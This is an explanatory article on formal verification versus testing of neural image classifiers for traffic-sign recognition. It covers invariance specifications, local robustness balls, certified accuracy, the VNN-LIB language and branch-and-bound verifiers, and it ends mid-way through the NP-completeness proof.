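# Why the general safety properties of image classifiers are tested rather than proved

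## The properties engineers want and the two ways to check them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until the network gives the right category for most of a large collection of labelled pictures, so nobody writes down the rule that separates the categories. Carmakers use such classifiers to read traffic signs. A camera photographs the road, other software cuts out the patch that seems to hold a sign, and the classifier labels the patch as a stop sign, a speed limit or something else.

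The engineers want the classifier to answer "stop sign" whenever a stop sign is there, and many of the things they worry about have nothing to do with the sign itself. The car may come out of a side road, so that the camera sees the sign at a slant. It may be dusk, or the sun may be low behind the sign. The background may be a brick wall or a hedge. The camera may be half a degree out of line because a mechanic removed it to replace the windscreen. None of this changes the right answer, so the engineers want the classifier to have *invariance*, which means that its answer stays the same when something irrelevant to the answer changes.

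Ordinary driving brings such changes all the time. According to *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a sign may fill only 10 by 10 pixels at 200 metres, and its outline distorts strongly as the car approaches. The askew camera is also a real concern, at least in the neighbouring field of robotics. A camera's position and orientation, six numbers in all, make up its *camera pose*. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) reports that the success rate of one model controlling robots that handle objects fell by 16 percentage points when the cameras moved away from the poses used in training. A second model, designed for such moves, lost 0.81 points. Neither model is a classifier, so the figures do not apply to stop signs, but they suggest that a network's sensitivity to camera pose depends a good deal on how engineers build and train it.

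### What the classifier computes

To a computer, a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 12,288 numbers: a red, a green and a blue brightness for each pixel. The network passes this list through a stack of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a step that multiplies the incoming numbers by a table of fixed weights, adds a fixed offset to each result and then applies a simple function. A common choice of function replaces every negative number with zero. The last layer produces one score for each category, or *class*, and the class with the highest score is the answer. A widely used collection of German traffic signs has 43 classes, so a classifier for it turns each picture into 43 scores.

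Write $f_1(x), \dots, f_n(x)$ for the scores of picture $x$, and $c$ for the class that wins. The *margin* is the winner's lead over the runner-up:

$$m(x) = f_c(x) - \max_{j \neq c} f_j(x)$$

If "stop sign" scores 9.1, "no entry" scores 6.4 and everything else scores less, the margin is 2.7. If $c$ stays fixed at "stop sign" while the picture changes, the answer stays the same as long as the margin is above zero. Once the margin is below zero, another class has a higher score. Invariance therefore depends on the lowest margin across all the pictures that a given change can produce. The margin on the original picture isn't enough to determine this, because a lead of 2.7 is large enough if the scores barely move when the light fades, but not if they swing by 5.

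### Testing and verification

Engineers can check for these properties by testing or by verification. *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) describes testing as "evaluating the system in several conditions and observing its behavior". It describes verification as giving a convincing argument that the system will behave properly across a very wide range of conditions, including ones nobody has tried. Verification has since acquired a stricter sense for neural networks. A *specification* is a mathematical statement of which inputs it covers and which outputs it allows for them, and *verification* is a proof that the network meets the specification for every input covered.

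Engineers usually test a classifier on a *held-out test set*, labelled pictures that they keep out of training and use to estimate accuracy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a small traffic-sign network trained only on German pictures. The network classified 96.45% of German test pictures correctly. Its accuracy was 88.17% on Belgian signs, with the classes restricted to those that both countries share, and 81.50% on Chinese signs. Engineers who tested it only on German pictures could not have seen that drop. Researchers call the cause a *distribution shift*, a difference between the pictures a model was trained or tested on and those it is used on.

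Goodfellow and Papernot's main complaint about testing was that finding $n$ inputs on which a system fails shows that at least $n$ such inputs exist, when an engineer would much rather know that at most $n$ do. They quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said of software in general that testing shows the presence of bugs and never their absence. A random sample can, however, support an upper limit on the failure rate, though only with a stated confidence and only for conditions like those sampled.

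A proof would close that gap. By 2017, researchers had begun to produce proofs of *local robustness*, which means that the classifier gives the same answer for all images within a stated distance of one given image. The distance is usually a cap on how much each pixel may change. With a cap of 2/255, for instance, each brightness value may independently move up or down by as much as two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A verifier, the program that searches for the proof, may find one, find a *counterexample* (an input covered by the specification on which the network gives a forbidden output), or run out of time.

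Ladner and colleagues report all three outcomes for a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. It classified 83.54% of 10,000 test photographs correctly. With a cap of 2/255 and up to 1,000 seconds per photograph, a leading verifier proved local robustness for 66.04%. This is the network's *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that are classified correctly and proved locally robust. The verifier ran out of time on 6.58%. That leaves roughly 11% that the network classified correctly but would misclassify after a change too faint for most people to notice.

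Goodfellow and Papernot saw two limits to proofs of this kind. The first is that nobody can list all the images around which the classifier's answer should stay constant. A proof about one photograph of a stop sign holds for that photograph and its close neighbours, but nobody can list the photographs that will be taken next winter. The second is that the neighbourhoods are "somewhat arbitrary and conservative". Researchers kept them small because people agree that a barely visible change doesn't alter what a picture shows. The true region of pictures that show a stop sign is surely much larger, and no simple measure of distance describes its shape. If the camera moves slightly to the left, a pixel at the edge of the letter S can change from white to red, which far exceeds a cap of 2/255. The neighbourhood also contains many images with faint speckle patterns that no camera is likely to record.

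That was the position in 2017, when the authors judged the field to be in its infancy; the first verifier they described had handled networks with fewer than a dozen hidden units. By the 2026 competition, in which research groups run their verifiers on a shared set of problems, one tool proved all 18 pixel-change properties for a network with 138 million adjustable numbers, and 93 of 100 properties about an indoor camera that moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Verifiers have done much worse on traffic signs. The competition produced no proofs and 36 counterexamples for 45 properties of the German-trained network and two others like it. The method in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) can handle camera movement when the object is flat, but it proved invariance for none of the paper's 100 traffic-sign images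 when the camera turned by up to 5 degrees or shifted by up to a metre.

Verification can now handle far larger networks, but the two limits have barely changed. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) still describes neural network verification as focused only on local robustness.

### The three inputs of a proof

A formal proof requires a model of the system, a model of the environment in which the system works, and a property the system should have there. Given all three, a verifier can try to show that the property holds in every situation the environment model allows.

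Sometimes all three are available. One long-standing set of problems in the competition concerns 45 small networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers that describe the state of the aircraft. An engineer can write the environment as a range for each number, and the property as a condition on which of the five advisories the network gives. In 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 of these problems, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47.

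Engineers have a complete mathematical model of the stop-sign classifier. The network is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple functions, and they know every number in it. But the network is so large that searching for a proof takes a lot of computation.

Engineers lack a model of the environment, which would have to specify which combinations of street, weather, sign, lens and camera pose can occur, and exactly which pixels each one produces. Instead, they have collections of images. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, assembled one such collection, TS-1M, from public datasets and internet sources. It contains over a million images in 454 categories, covering sun, rain and fog, as well as daylight, night and backlight. These images show examples of what the environment can produce, but they do not establish the limits of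 what it can produce. Zhao and colleagues caution that high accuracy on benchmark datasets does not necessarily carry over to the road.

Part of the property is also missing, because nobody can write "this picture shows a stop sign" as a formula over pixels. Bollig gives the same example with dogs and cats, and adds that anyone who could write such a formula would probably not need the network. Invariance avoids defining a stop sign by only comparing the network's outputs with each other. But engineers want the answer to stay the same for *the same sign from another angle*, and specifying which pictures those are requires an environment model, which nobody has. Local robustness doesn't need that model because it considers only pixel changes up to a set limit. In *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM-Based Specifications*, Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) write that standard methods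 verify invariance to changes defined by a formula, but not to changes in the object's pose, the viewpoint or what blocks the view.

### Average accuracy and invariance

A good test score doesn't establish invariance, because accuracy on a test set is an average and invariance is a claim about every view of an object. DeepMind (2019) similarly distinguished the average-case performance that a test set reveals from acceptable performance in the worst case, and the gap between the two can be surprisingly large. Goodfellow and Papernot held that testing on naturally occurring inputs is enough for traditional applications of machine learning, but they were thinking mostly of attackers. Invariance also matters when there is no attacker, as when a classifier has to recognize a stop sign at dusk.

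Suppose a tester photographs 1,000 objects from 50 views each, and the classifier gets 99% of the 50,000 pictures right. If each of the 500 errors falls on a different object, the classifier is right from every view for only 50% of the objects. If the errors instead fill all 50 views of ten objects, that share is 99%. In general, with $k$ views per object and a share $e$ of wrong answers, the share of objects that the classifier gets right from every view can be anywhere from $1 - ke$ (or zero, if that is negative) to $1 - e$. If errors were independent across views, the share in this example would be $0.99^{50}$, about 60%. Errors are probably not independent, since neighbouring views look alike, so the average accuracy alone gives little idea of where in the range a particular classifier falls.

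Being right from every view is also a stronger demand than invariance. In the case where the errors pile up, the classifier might give each of the ten bad objects the same wrong name from all 50 angles, which would make it perfectly invariant across those views. A program that answers "stop sign" to everything would be invariant too. The engineers need the classifier to be correct from at least one view, which a person can check, and invariant, so that it gives the same correct answer from the others. The case with the higher share is also not plainly better on the road, because a mistake in a single view may disappear a moment later as the car moves, while a sign misread from every angle will be misread by every car that passes.

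Some test sets include many views of each object. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) uses one with 590,400 computer-rendered pictures of household objects, showing each object from 72 views 5 degrees apart. A classifier that was right on 99% of the pictures could still get a view wrong for 72% of the objects. There is also evidence that such views are easy to find by searching. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) found that every classifier it tested was significantly less accurate on viewpoints chosen to mislead. A large network that came out best in one of its comparisons got 29.37% right. Those viewpoints were the worst that a search could find, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a camera would meet one by chance.

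Even if the classifier labeled all 72 views correctly, the angles between them would be unchecked. To cover those angles, the engineers would need a proof about each whole 5-degree interval, or some reason to believe that the classifier's answer doesn't change within it.

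## Why invariance to scene and viewpoint is hard to state formally

Before the engineers can prove anything about the angles between two photographs, they have to write down what they want to prove. The obvious candidate is "the network classifies every image of a stop sign as a stop sign". Write $S$ for the set of images that show a stop sign and $F(x)$ for the class with the highest score on image $x$. The requirement is then

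$$\forall x \in S:\quad F(x) = \text{stop sign}$$

where $\forall$ means "for every". The right half is easy. With 43 classes it amounts to 42 inequalities, one for each rival class whose score must stay below that of "stop sign". The left half needs $S$. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels can take about $10^{29{,}592}$ different forms, so nobody can list the ones that show a stop sign, and a rule for picking them out would already be a stop-sign classifier.

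Most software doesn't have this problem, because the specification is much simpler than the program. A sorting program may be intricate, but its specification is only that the output contains the same items as the input, in ascending order. Nobody knows a comparably short description of what a stop sign looks like in pixels. "A red octagon with the word STOP on it" still leaves "red", "octagon" and "word" to be defined in pixels. At dusk the red pixels are nearly brown, from the side the octagon looks squashed, and snow may cover the letters.

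Seshia, Desai and colleagues judged it "very hard, if not impossible" to write a formal specification for a task that mimics human perception (*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, 2018). *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) gives the example of a network Audi developed to compute, from a camera image, the next point a car should steer for. When the road bends strongly to the right, the network should never suggest steering strongly to the left. An engineer can write "strongly to the left" in one line, as a range of output values, but the paper calls it "practically impossible" to write "the road bends strongly to the right" as constraints on pixels.

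Dropping the condition and covering all possible images doesn't work either. The verifier then always finds counterexamples, but experts reject them because they have no texture or are otherwise too unlike anything a camera records.

### How much invariance to ask for

Invariance doesn't require a definition of a stop sign. Seshia and colleagues define a version called semantic invariance. It requires someone to divide the possible images into groups, and the network to give the same answer for any two images in the same group. In their example, a network that detects cars should give the same answer wherever the car is in the picture and however large it appears.

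The groups are hard to define because the changes are gradual. A handwritten 6 turned by one degree is still a 6, so the two pictures belong in one group. So do the pictures at one and two degrees, and so on. After 180 steps the group contains a 9. A network that was fully invariant to rotation would therefore have to misclassify one of the two digits.

Traffic signs have the same problem. The German "keep right" sign is a blue disc with a white arrow that points down and to the right. Rotated 90 degrees clockwise, it becomes "keep left", but a stop sign is still a stop sign when it hangs upside down. Engineers have to choose the range of rotations that should leave the classifier's output unchanged, and the right range differs from sign to sign.

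It can also differ between two pictures of the same sign. A flat sign that the camera sees at an angle $\theta$ from straight ahead looks narrower by a factor of $\cos\theta$. At 80 degrees, a sign that would be 40 pixels wide from the front is about 7 pixels wide, which may be enough to recognize it. A distant sign that would be 10 pixels wide shrinks to less than 2. Seen exactly edge-on, or behind a parked van, any sign leaves nothing to recognize, and "stop sign" is no longer the answer the engineers should want. So the specification they need looks more like this:

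$$\forall t \in T(x):\quad F(x_t) = F(x)$$

$x_t$ is the picture $x$ after a change $t$, and $T(x)$ is the range of changes allowed for $x$. Nobody has a formula for $T(x)$ that matches what people can recognize, so someone has to choose the range. If it is too narrow, the proof leaves out views the car will meet. If it is too wide, even an excellent classifier fails, and the verifier returns counterexamples that nobody would call mistakes.

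### The ball of pixel changes

Most verification research uses a range that requires no judgement about the scene, namely the cap on pixel changes in local robustness. With $x$ for the labelled picture, $x'$ for a changed one and $\varepsilon$ for the cap, the specification is

$$\forall x':\quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x') = F(x)$$

The expression on the left is the largest change to any single value, and the arrow means "implies". Researchers call the set of images covered a *ball* around $x$. The label on $x$ stands in for the missing definition of a stop sign. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives sensor noise as one reason to want such proofs. The ball suits noise well because noise changes each value slightly, more or less independently of the others.

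Local robustness requires a network to give the same answer for every picture whose pixels each differ from the original by at most $\varepsilon$. This suits movement badly. Take a greyscale picture of 64 by 64 pixels whose left half is black (0) and whose right half is white (1), and move the edge one pixel to the right. One pixel in each row goes from white to black. Only 64 of the 4,096 pixels change, but each changes by its full range, so a ball that contains the shifted picture needs $\varepsilon = 1$. Every pixel can then take any value, so the ball contains every possible picture of that size, whatever it shows. A network is locally robust in that ball only if it gives the same answer for all of them.

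Even if the edge moves by only half a pixel, the pixels it crosses change by 0.5, because they record the average of black and white. A ball that includes this change needs $\varepsilon$ to be at least 0.5, and such a ball around any purely black-and-white picture also contains the uniformly grey picture, in which every pixel is 0.5. If two black-and-white pictures have different labels, local robustness at both would require two different labels for the same grey picture.

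With a cap of 2/255, the ball covers edge movements of up to 2/255 of a pixel, or roughly 1/128. The mechanic put the camera back half a degree out of line, which moves the picture by 16 pixels if the lens spreads 60 degrees over 1,920 pixels. The software that cuts out the sign will undo most of that shift, but the remaining error will probably be more than a hundredth of a pixel.

Researchers also use other distances. *FocusBranch* (2026) considers attackers who may change a limited number of pixels by any amount. This works better for the half-black, half-white picture, since a limit of 64 pixels allows the shifted version and keeps 98% of the pixels unchanged. But it also allows any repainting of an 8-by-8 block of pixels. Few photographs are half black and half white, though, and when a picture of a brick wall shifts by one pixel, nearly all of its pixels change.

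### The dispute over proofs in balls

Researchers disagree about whether proofs that cover only a ball of small pixel changes around an image are still worth having. Both sides accept that the ball leaves out most of what invariance to scene and viewpoint requires.

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend proofs of robustness within an ℓp ball. Critics object that the ball is too weak, because real attackers needn't keep their changes within its limit, and also too strong, because it assumes an attacker with complete control over the pixels. The paper replies that robustness in a ball is a minimal requirement for using a network where security matters, and that nobody can formally define when two images mean the same thing. A second network could be trained to judge that, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, so a proof that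 relied on the judge would not be sound. The paper also notes that the methods can be extended to changes such as rotation. The rotated versions of a picture don't form a ball, but a verifier can work with a range of angles.

They also prove a theorem about certified accuracy on unseen images. It assumes that images with different true labels are always at least $2\varepsilon$ apart, and that an image's true label never changes within a distance of $\varepsilon$. Under these assumptions, the certified accuracy over all the images the network will receive is a lower bound on its accuracy after any changes up to $\varepsilon$, even if an attacker chooses them. A certified accuracy of 66% on a test set would then suggest at least 66% accuracy under attack, give or take sampling error, provided the test images resemble the ones in use.

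Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more sceptical. They argue that a certificate only gives a distance within which the classifier's answer stays the same, not whether that answer is right. They add that the balls usually certified around an input are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. Their main worry is that users who hear the word "guaranteed" will neglect other precautions, which would make the certificates "security theater". They acknowledge the reply that partial protection is better than none, but think false confidence is likely enough to outweigh that benefit.

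Mangal and colleagues prove that an image which passes a robustness check during use cannot be an adversarial example, meaning an image that an attacker has altered to change the network's answer, if the attacker changed it by no more than the certified distance. Cullen and colleagues are also right that adversarial examples can earn certificates, because an attacker can make a larger change. If the certified distance is 2/255, an attacker who changes pixels by 10/255 may produce an image that gets the same wrong answer as every image within 2/255 of it. A camera at a slant can also produce such an image, without any attacker.

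For a classifier that reads road signs, the defenders' case is therefore strongest for sensor noise and for attackers who can make small changes to the pixels, but weak for changes of viewpoint. Robustness in small balls isn't enough for invariance to camera movement. Strictly speaking, it isn't necessary either, since a network could be right about every picture a camera can take and still fail on some speckle pattern inside the ball. Researchers haven't settled the matter. Johnson (2025), who helps organise the yearly verification competition, asked in *Is Neural Network Verification Useful and What Is Next?* whether the past decade's progress has been useful so far.

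### Pairs of images

Local robustness holds one image fixed and varies the other. A specification can also let both vary:

$$\forall x_1, x_2:\quad \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x_1) = F(x_2)$$

Researchers call this global robustness. It would cover photographs not yet taken as well as existing ones, but no useful classifier satisfies it. If a picture of a stop sign is blended into a picture of a no-entry sign in steps smaller than $\varepsilon$, the classifier's answer has to change at some step, and the two pictures on either side of that step violate global robustness. Cullen and colleagues describe one remedy, which lets the classifier abstain near the boundary between two classes. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes another, which tolerates changes of answer only for inputs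 close to that boundary.

Pairs of images are more useful for stating a particular change. Multiplying every brightness value by 0.8 is simple arithmetic, so the engineers can require the classifier to give the same answer for $x$ and $0.8x$ without a label for either. This covers a picture that is darker all over, but not dusk, when the sky fades, the street lamps come on and the sign lights up in the headlights.

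A new viewpoint is harder still, because the second picture isn't a function of the first. It may show the side of the post, or a piece of wall that the sign had hidden from the first camera. Seshia and colleagues suggest comparing descriptions of the scene instead of pictures. Two descriptions count as close if, for example, their cars and pedestrians are in nearly the same places. A renderer turns each description into a picture for the network, so the specification covers only the pictures that the renderer can produce.

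### Labelled images as the specification

In machine learning, the labelled images usually serve as the specification, which requires the network to output $y_i$ for each image $x_i$ with label $y_i$. This specification is formal, and engineers can check it by running the network once on each image. It also captures what people mean by a stop sign better than any formula could, because people chose the labels. But it doesn't specify the correct output for any other image, such as one of the same sign from an angle between two labelled views.

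To cover more inputs, researchers combine the labels with balls, which are small regions around individual images. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the inputs a network will receive in operation usually have no precise mathematical definition, and that the most common substitute is the union of such regions around the training images. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) similarly says that designers would ideally like to know about all the "relevant" balls, not just one.

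Such a union covers little, as the example of the black-and-white edge suggests. A ball with a cap of 2/255 covers about 1/64 of a pixel of the edge's movement, counting both directions, so covering one pixel of movement takes about 64 photographs. A camera pose consists of six numbers. If each moved the edges in the picture independently of the others, covering one pixel of movement in all six would take $64^6$, or about 69 billion, photographs of one sign in one light.

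### Requirements on the whole car

The engineers could also stop trying to specify the classifier and specify the car. Seshia and colleagues give the example of an automatic braking system, whose purpose is to keep a safe distance from every obstacle:

$$\mathbf{G}\,[\,\text{moving} \Rightarrow \text{dist}(\text{car}, \text{obstacle}) > \Delta\,]$$

Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "at all times", and $\Delta$ is the smallest safe distance. The formula contains no pixels, so nobody has to define what a pedestrian looks like. The corresponding requirement for stop signs would be that the car always halts before the line.

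Such a requirement also distinguishes harmful mistakes from harmless ones. Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 50 km/h and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs about 19 metres to stop. If the sign first comes into view at 200 metres, the car has 13 seconds before it must brake, and a camera running at 30 frames per second takes about 390 pictures in that time. The classifier could misread most of them without causing any harm, as long as the car's software identifies the sign in time. A specification that demands the right answer on every picture is much stricter than safe stopping requires.

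The engineers face the same difficulty when they try to prove the requirement. Whether the car halts depends on the classifier's answer, which depends on the pictures, so the proof needs a model of how streets turn into pictures. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a related obstacle they call the embedding gap. People state requirements in distances and speeds, while a network takes and returns lists of numbers, and someone has to specify how to translate between the two before a proof about the network can support a proof about the whole program. For a camera, that translation has to cover the whole process that turns a street into pixels.

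Seshia and colleagues worked backwards from requirements on the whole system to constraints on the network's inputs. They describe these constraints as guidance on where to search for counterexamples, not as a specification of the network. The constraints are therefore useful for testing, but they don't give a verifier a property of the classifier to prove.

### Definitions that another network supplies

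A second network might learn a property that nobody can define formally, such as "the road bends to the right". *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* attaches a small extra network to the late layers of Audi's steering network. People label training images by whether the road bends to the right, and the extra network learns to predict those labels from the steering network's internal values. The verifier, which only has to analyse the last few layers, then searches for internal values that the extra network classifies as a right-hand bend but for which the steering network outputs far left.

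The verifier considers only internal values within the limits that the training images produced. In use, a monitor has to raise a warning whenever a value falls outside those limits, because the proof no longer applies. On data from a stretch of the A9 motorway, this method proved that the network never suggests the far left when the road bends right. It couldn't prove that the network never suggests going straight ahead, and the suspected cause was the network itself.

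These proofs cover only the images that the extra network recognizes as right-hand bends. It may miss some, in which case the guarantee holds only with a certain probability. The extra network hardly learned to recognize some other properties at all. For example, it did little better than chance at detecting traffic in the neighbouring lanes, probably because the steering network discards such information before its last layers.

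In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024), Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues take their definitions from CLIP, a network that OpenAI had already trained. CLIP turns each picture or caption into a list of 512 numbers, and it is trained to give a picture and its caption similar lists. To measure how strongly a picture shows wheels, the researchers average CLIP's lists for several captions about wheels and compute how closely the picture's list points in the same direction as that average. Engineers can then write specifications in words, such as "if the network outputs *truck*, the picture shows wheels more strongly than ears".

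To check such a statement about another classifier, the researchers fitted a linear map from the classifier's internal numbers to CLIP's. Their classifier sorted pictures into ten classes with 96.73% accuracy. Each check took a few seconds at most because they only had to analyse the classifier's last layer. But the map was imperfect. In one case CLIP recognized a plane correctly, but the classifier's internal numbers, once mapped to CLIP's, indicated a ship.

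This language is appealing for traffic signs because "octagonal" and "red" would mean the same thing from any angle. But the words would mean whatever CLIP has learned to associate with them, and the researchers state that their verification is sound only relative to that interpretation. Mangal, the first author, and colleagues had warned against this kind of judging network in a paper a year earlier. The method also still needs a set of images to cover. The researchers tried ranges of internal values taken from real pictures, and called a mathematical description of realistic images an unsolved problem.

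### What specification languages can express

Engineers have to write each requirement in a form that a verifier can read. The standard language is VNN-LIB, whose first version could describe only one network with one input and one output, mostly through lists of bounds on individual values. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the one-line formula for local robustness becomes a couple of thousand lines for a small greyscale image.

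*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version with a precise grammar and a mathematical definition of what each query means. A query can now include several networks, several copies of one network, and values from hidden layers. This makes properties of paired images much easier to state. To write the darkening example, an engineer declares the classifier and an identical copy, sets each value in the copy's input to 0.8 times the matching value in the first input, and asserts that the two answers differ. The verifier proves the property by showing that no pair of inputs meets all these conditions. Under version 1.0, engineers first had to merge the two copies into one larger network, so the file they verified was not the file they used.

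Networks run on numbers with limited digits, but many verifiers treat those numbers as exact, so a network can violate a property that the verifier has "proved". The new version also makes the assumption of exact numbers explicit, because an engineer who accepts this risk must now declare the values in the query as real numbers.

Adoption of VNN-LIB 2.0 has been quick. Ladner and colleagues report that every set of problems in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version in it. The verifiers could handle most of these and fell back on version 1.0 for the rest, and the organisers want to switch completely next year. Two more ambitious languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, let an engineer define a property once and apply it to every image in a dataset, which VNN-LIB cannot do by itself.

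The conditions in a VNN-LIB 2.0 query are additions, subtractions, multiplications and comparisons of individual values, joined by "and" and "or". To express "the same sign from 5 degrees further left", an engineer must either find arithmetic that turns one picture into the other or include a second network that generates the new picture.

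## How a verifier proves a property of a network, and how far it scales

To prove a specification such as local robustness around one photograph of a stop sign, a verifier has to account for every picture the specification covers. With a cap of 2/255, each of the 12,288 values in a 64-by-64 colour picture can take up to five levels, which makes about $10^{8{,}589}$ pictures, too many to try one by one. The verifier instead calculates limits that hold for all of them at once. If the lowest margin that these limits allow is above zero, no picture in the ball gets a different answer.

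### Bounds on a tiny network

The calculation is easiest to follow on a network small enough to check by hand. Its input is a single number $x$ between −1 and 1. It has two hidden units, which are numbers that the network computes on the way to its output. Both use the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, which researchers call *ReLU*, short for rectified linear unit:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad y = 1.5 - h_1 - h_2$$

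The verifier must prove that $y$ is always positive. If $y$ were a classifier's margin, this would mean that the classifier's answer never changes. The property holds because, for any $x$, one hidden unit is zero and the other equals $|x|$, so $y$ never falls below 0.5. But nobody can spot such a shortcut in a network with millions of units, so a verifier needs a procedure that doesn't rely on one.

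The procedure that needs the least computation, *interval bound propagation*, computes a lower and an upper bound for each number in the network. Both $x$ and $-x$ lie between −1 and 1, so both hidden units lie between 0 and 1. The output is lowest if both are 1, which gives 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is below zero, so the verifier has not proved the property. It hasn't found a counterexample either, because $h_1 = 1$ requires $x = 1$ and $h_2 = 1$ requires $x = -1$. The intervals give the range of each unit but don't record that both units depend on the same $x$.

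For a layer that multiplies its inputs by a table of weights $W$ and adds offsets $b$, the general rule is

$$l' = W^{+} l + W^{-} u + b, \qquad u' = W^{+} u + W^{-} l + b$$

where $l$ and $u$ are the lowest and highest inputs, $l'$ and $u'$ are the limits on the results, $W^{+}$ contains only the positive weights and $W^{-}$ only the negative ones. Each layer loses more of the links between units, so in a deep network the intervals soon become too wide to prove anything.

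Splitting the input at $x = 0$ solves the problem here. For $x$ between 0 and 1, $h_2$ is zero and $h_1$ is at most 1, so $y$ is at least 0.5. The other half gives the same result with the two units swapped. The two halves cover every input, so the verifier has proved that $y$ is at least 0.5, which is its exact minimum.

The verifier can also reach 0.5 without splitting if it uses sloping lines as limits. Suppose the number $z$ that enters a ReLU lies between a negative $l$ and a positive $u$. The graph of ReLU is flat up to zero and then rises, so it never goes above the straight line that joins its two ends:

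$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l)$$

In the example this gives $h_1 \le (x+1)/2$ and $h_2 \le (1-x)/2$. When the verifier adds the two limits, $x$ cancels and $h_1 + h_2$ is at most 1, so $y$ is at least 0.5. The limits preserve the link between the units because both are written in terms of $x$.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes how this works in a large network. The CROWN method works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with lines until only the inputs are left. The result is a weighted sum of pixel values, and finding its lowest value over a ball takes almost no computation.

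The verifier also needs a line below each ReLU. Any line $\lambda z$ with a slope $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 works, because it never exceeds $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Suppose the engineers also want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.6. A slope of 1 for $h_1$ and 0 for $h_2$ gives an upper limit of $1.5 - x$, which can be as high as 2.5. Equal slopes make $x$ cancel and give 1.5, which is exact. An extension called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes step by step to tighten the limit, much as training adjusts a network's weights. Every slope in this range gives a valid limit, so the verifier can stop adjusting them at any step.

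### Branch and bound

Even the best choice of lines can give a lower limit that is too low to prove the property. Take a network that computes $y = 0.4 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with two separate but identical hidden units, so that its output is always 0.4. To find a lower limit, the verifier has to put a line below the unit that it adds and a line above the unit that it subtracts, and the best pair of lines gives −0.1. Splitting the input range at $x = 0$ raises the limit to 0.4 in both halves, because each ReLU is a straight line on either side of zero and the two units cancel exactly.

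A picture has too many pixels for a verifier to split the range of each one. Verifiers of image classifiers therefore usually split on a hidden unit, treating the case where the number entering its ReLU is negative separately from the case where it isn't. Most of the leading tools combine such splits with bounds in a procedure called *branch and bound*:

1. Search briefly for a counterexample by changing the picture in whatever direction lowers the margin.
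2. Calculate a lower limit on the margin over the whole ball. If it is above zero against every rival class, the property is proved.
3. Otherwise, choose a hidden unit whose input could have either sign, and split the problem into two cases.
4. Calculate new limits for each case, discard the cases whose limit is above zero, and split the others again.
5. Stop when no cases are left, when a counterexample turns up or when time runs out.

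The bounds make this procedure *sound*, meaning it never reports a false property as proved. Bounds alone may leave a true property undecided, but splitting makes the procedure *complete* for ReLU networks, so that, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. This is because once the sign at every uncertain unit is fixed, the network is linear and the verifier can calculate its lowest margin exactly. But 50 uncertain units can produce up to $2^{50}$ cases, about a thousand trillion, so the procedure is practical only if the verifier can eliminate most cases early.

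The best-known tool of this kind is alpha-beta-CROWN. The "beta" refers to extra adjustable numbers that the verifier uses to include each split in its calculation of the bounds, so it doesn't have to solve a separate optimization problem for every case. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that this lets a graphics processor handle thousands of cases at once.

Memory, like time, limits the size of network a verifier can handle. One layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. Vorobyov and Ilyushin stored half of each layer's weights on each of two processors and assembled each layer only when the calculation reached it. This cut peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks without changing the bounds. The saving matters less with branch and bound, because the adjustable slopes take up more memory than the weights.

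### What NP-completeness implies

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is *NP-complete*. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, and that a fast method for deciding whether one exists would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit the proof to the paper that introduced Reluplex, an early verifier.

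The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In a puzzle of the type called 3-SAT, someone has to make each of several variables true or false so that every clause on a list holds, and each clause has the form "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single hidden unit can detect that this clause fails:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - c)$$

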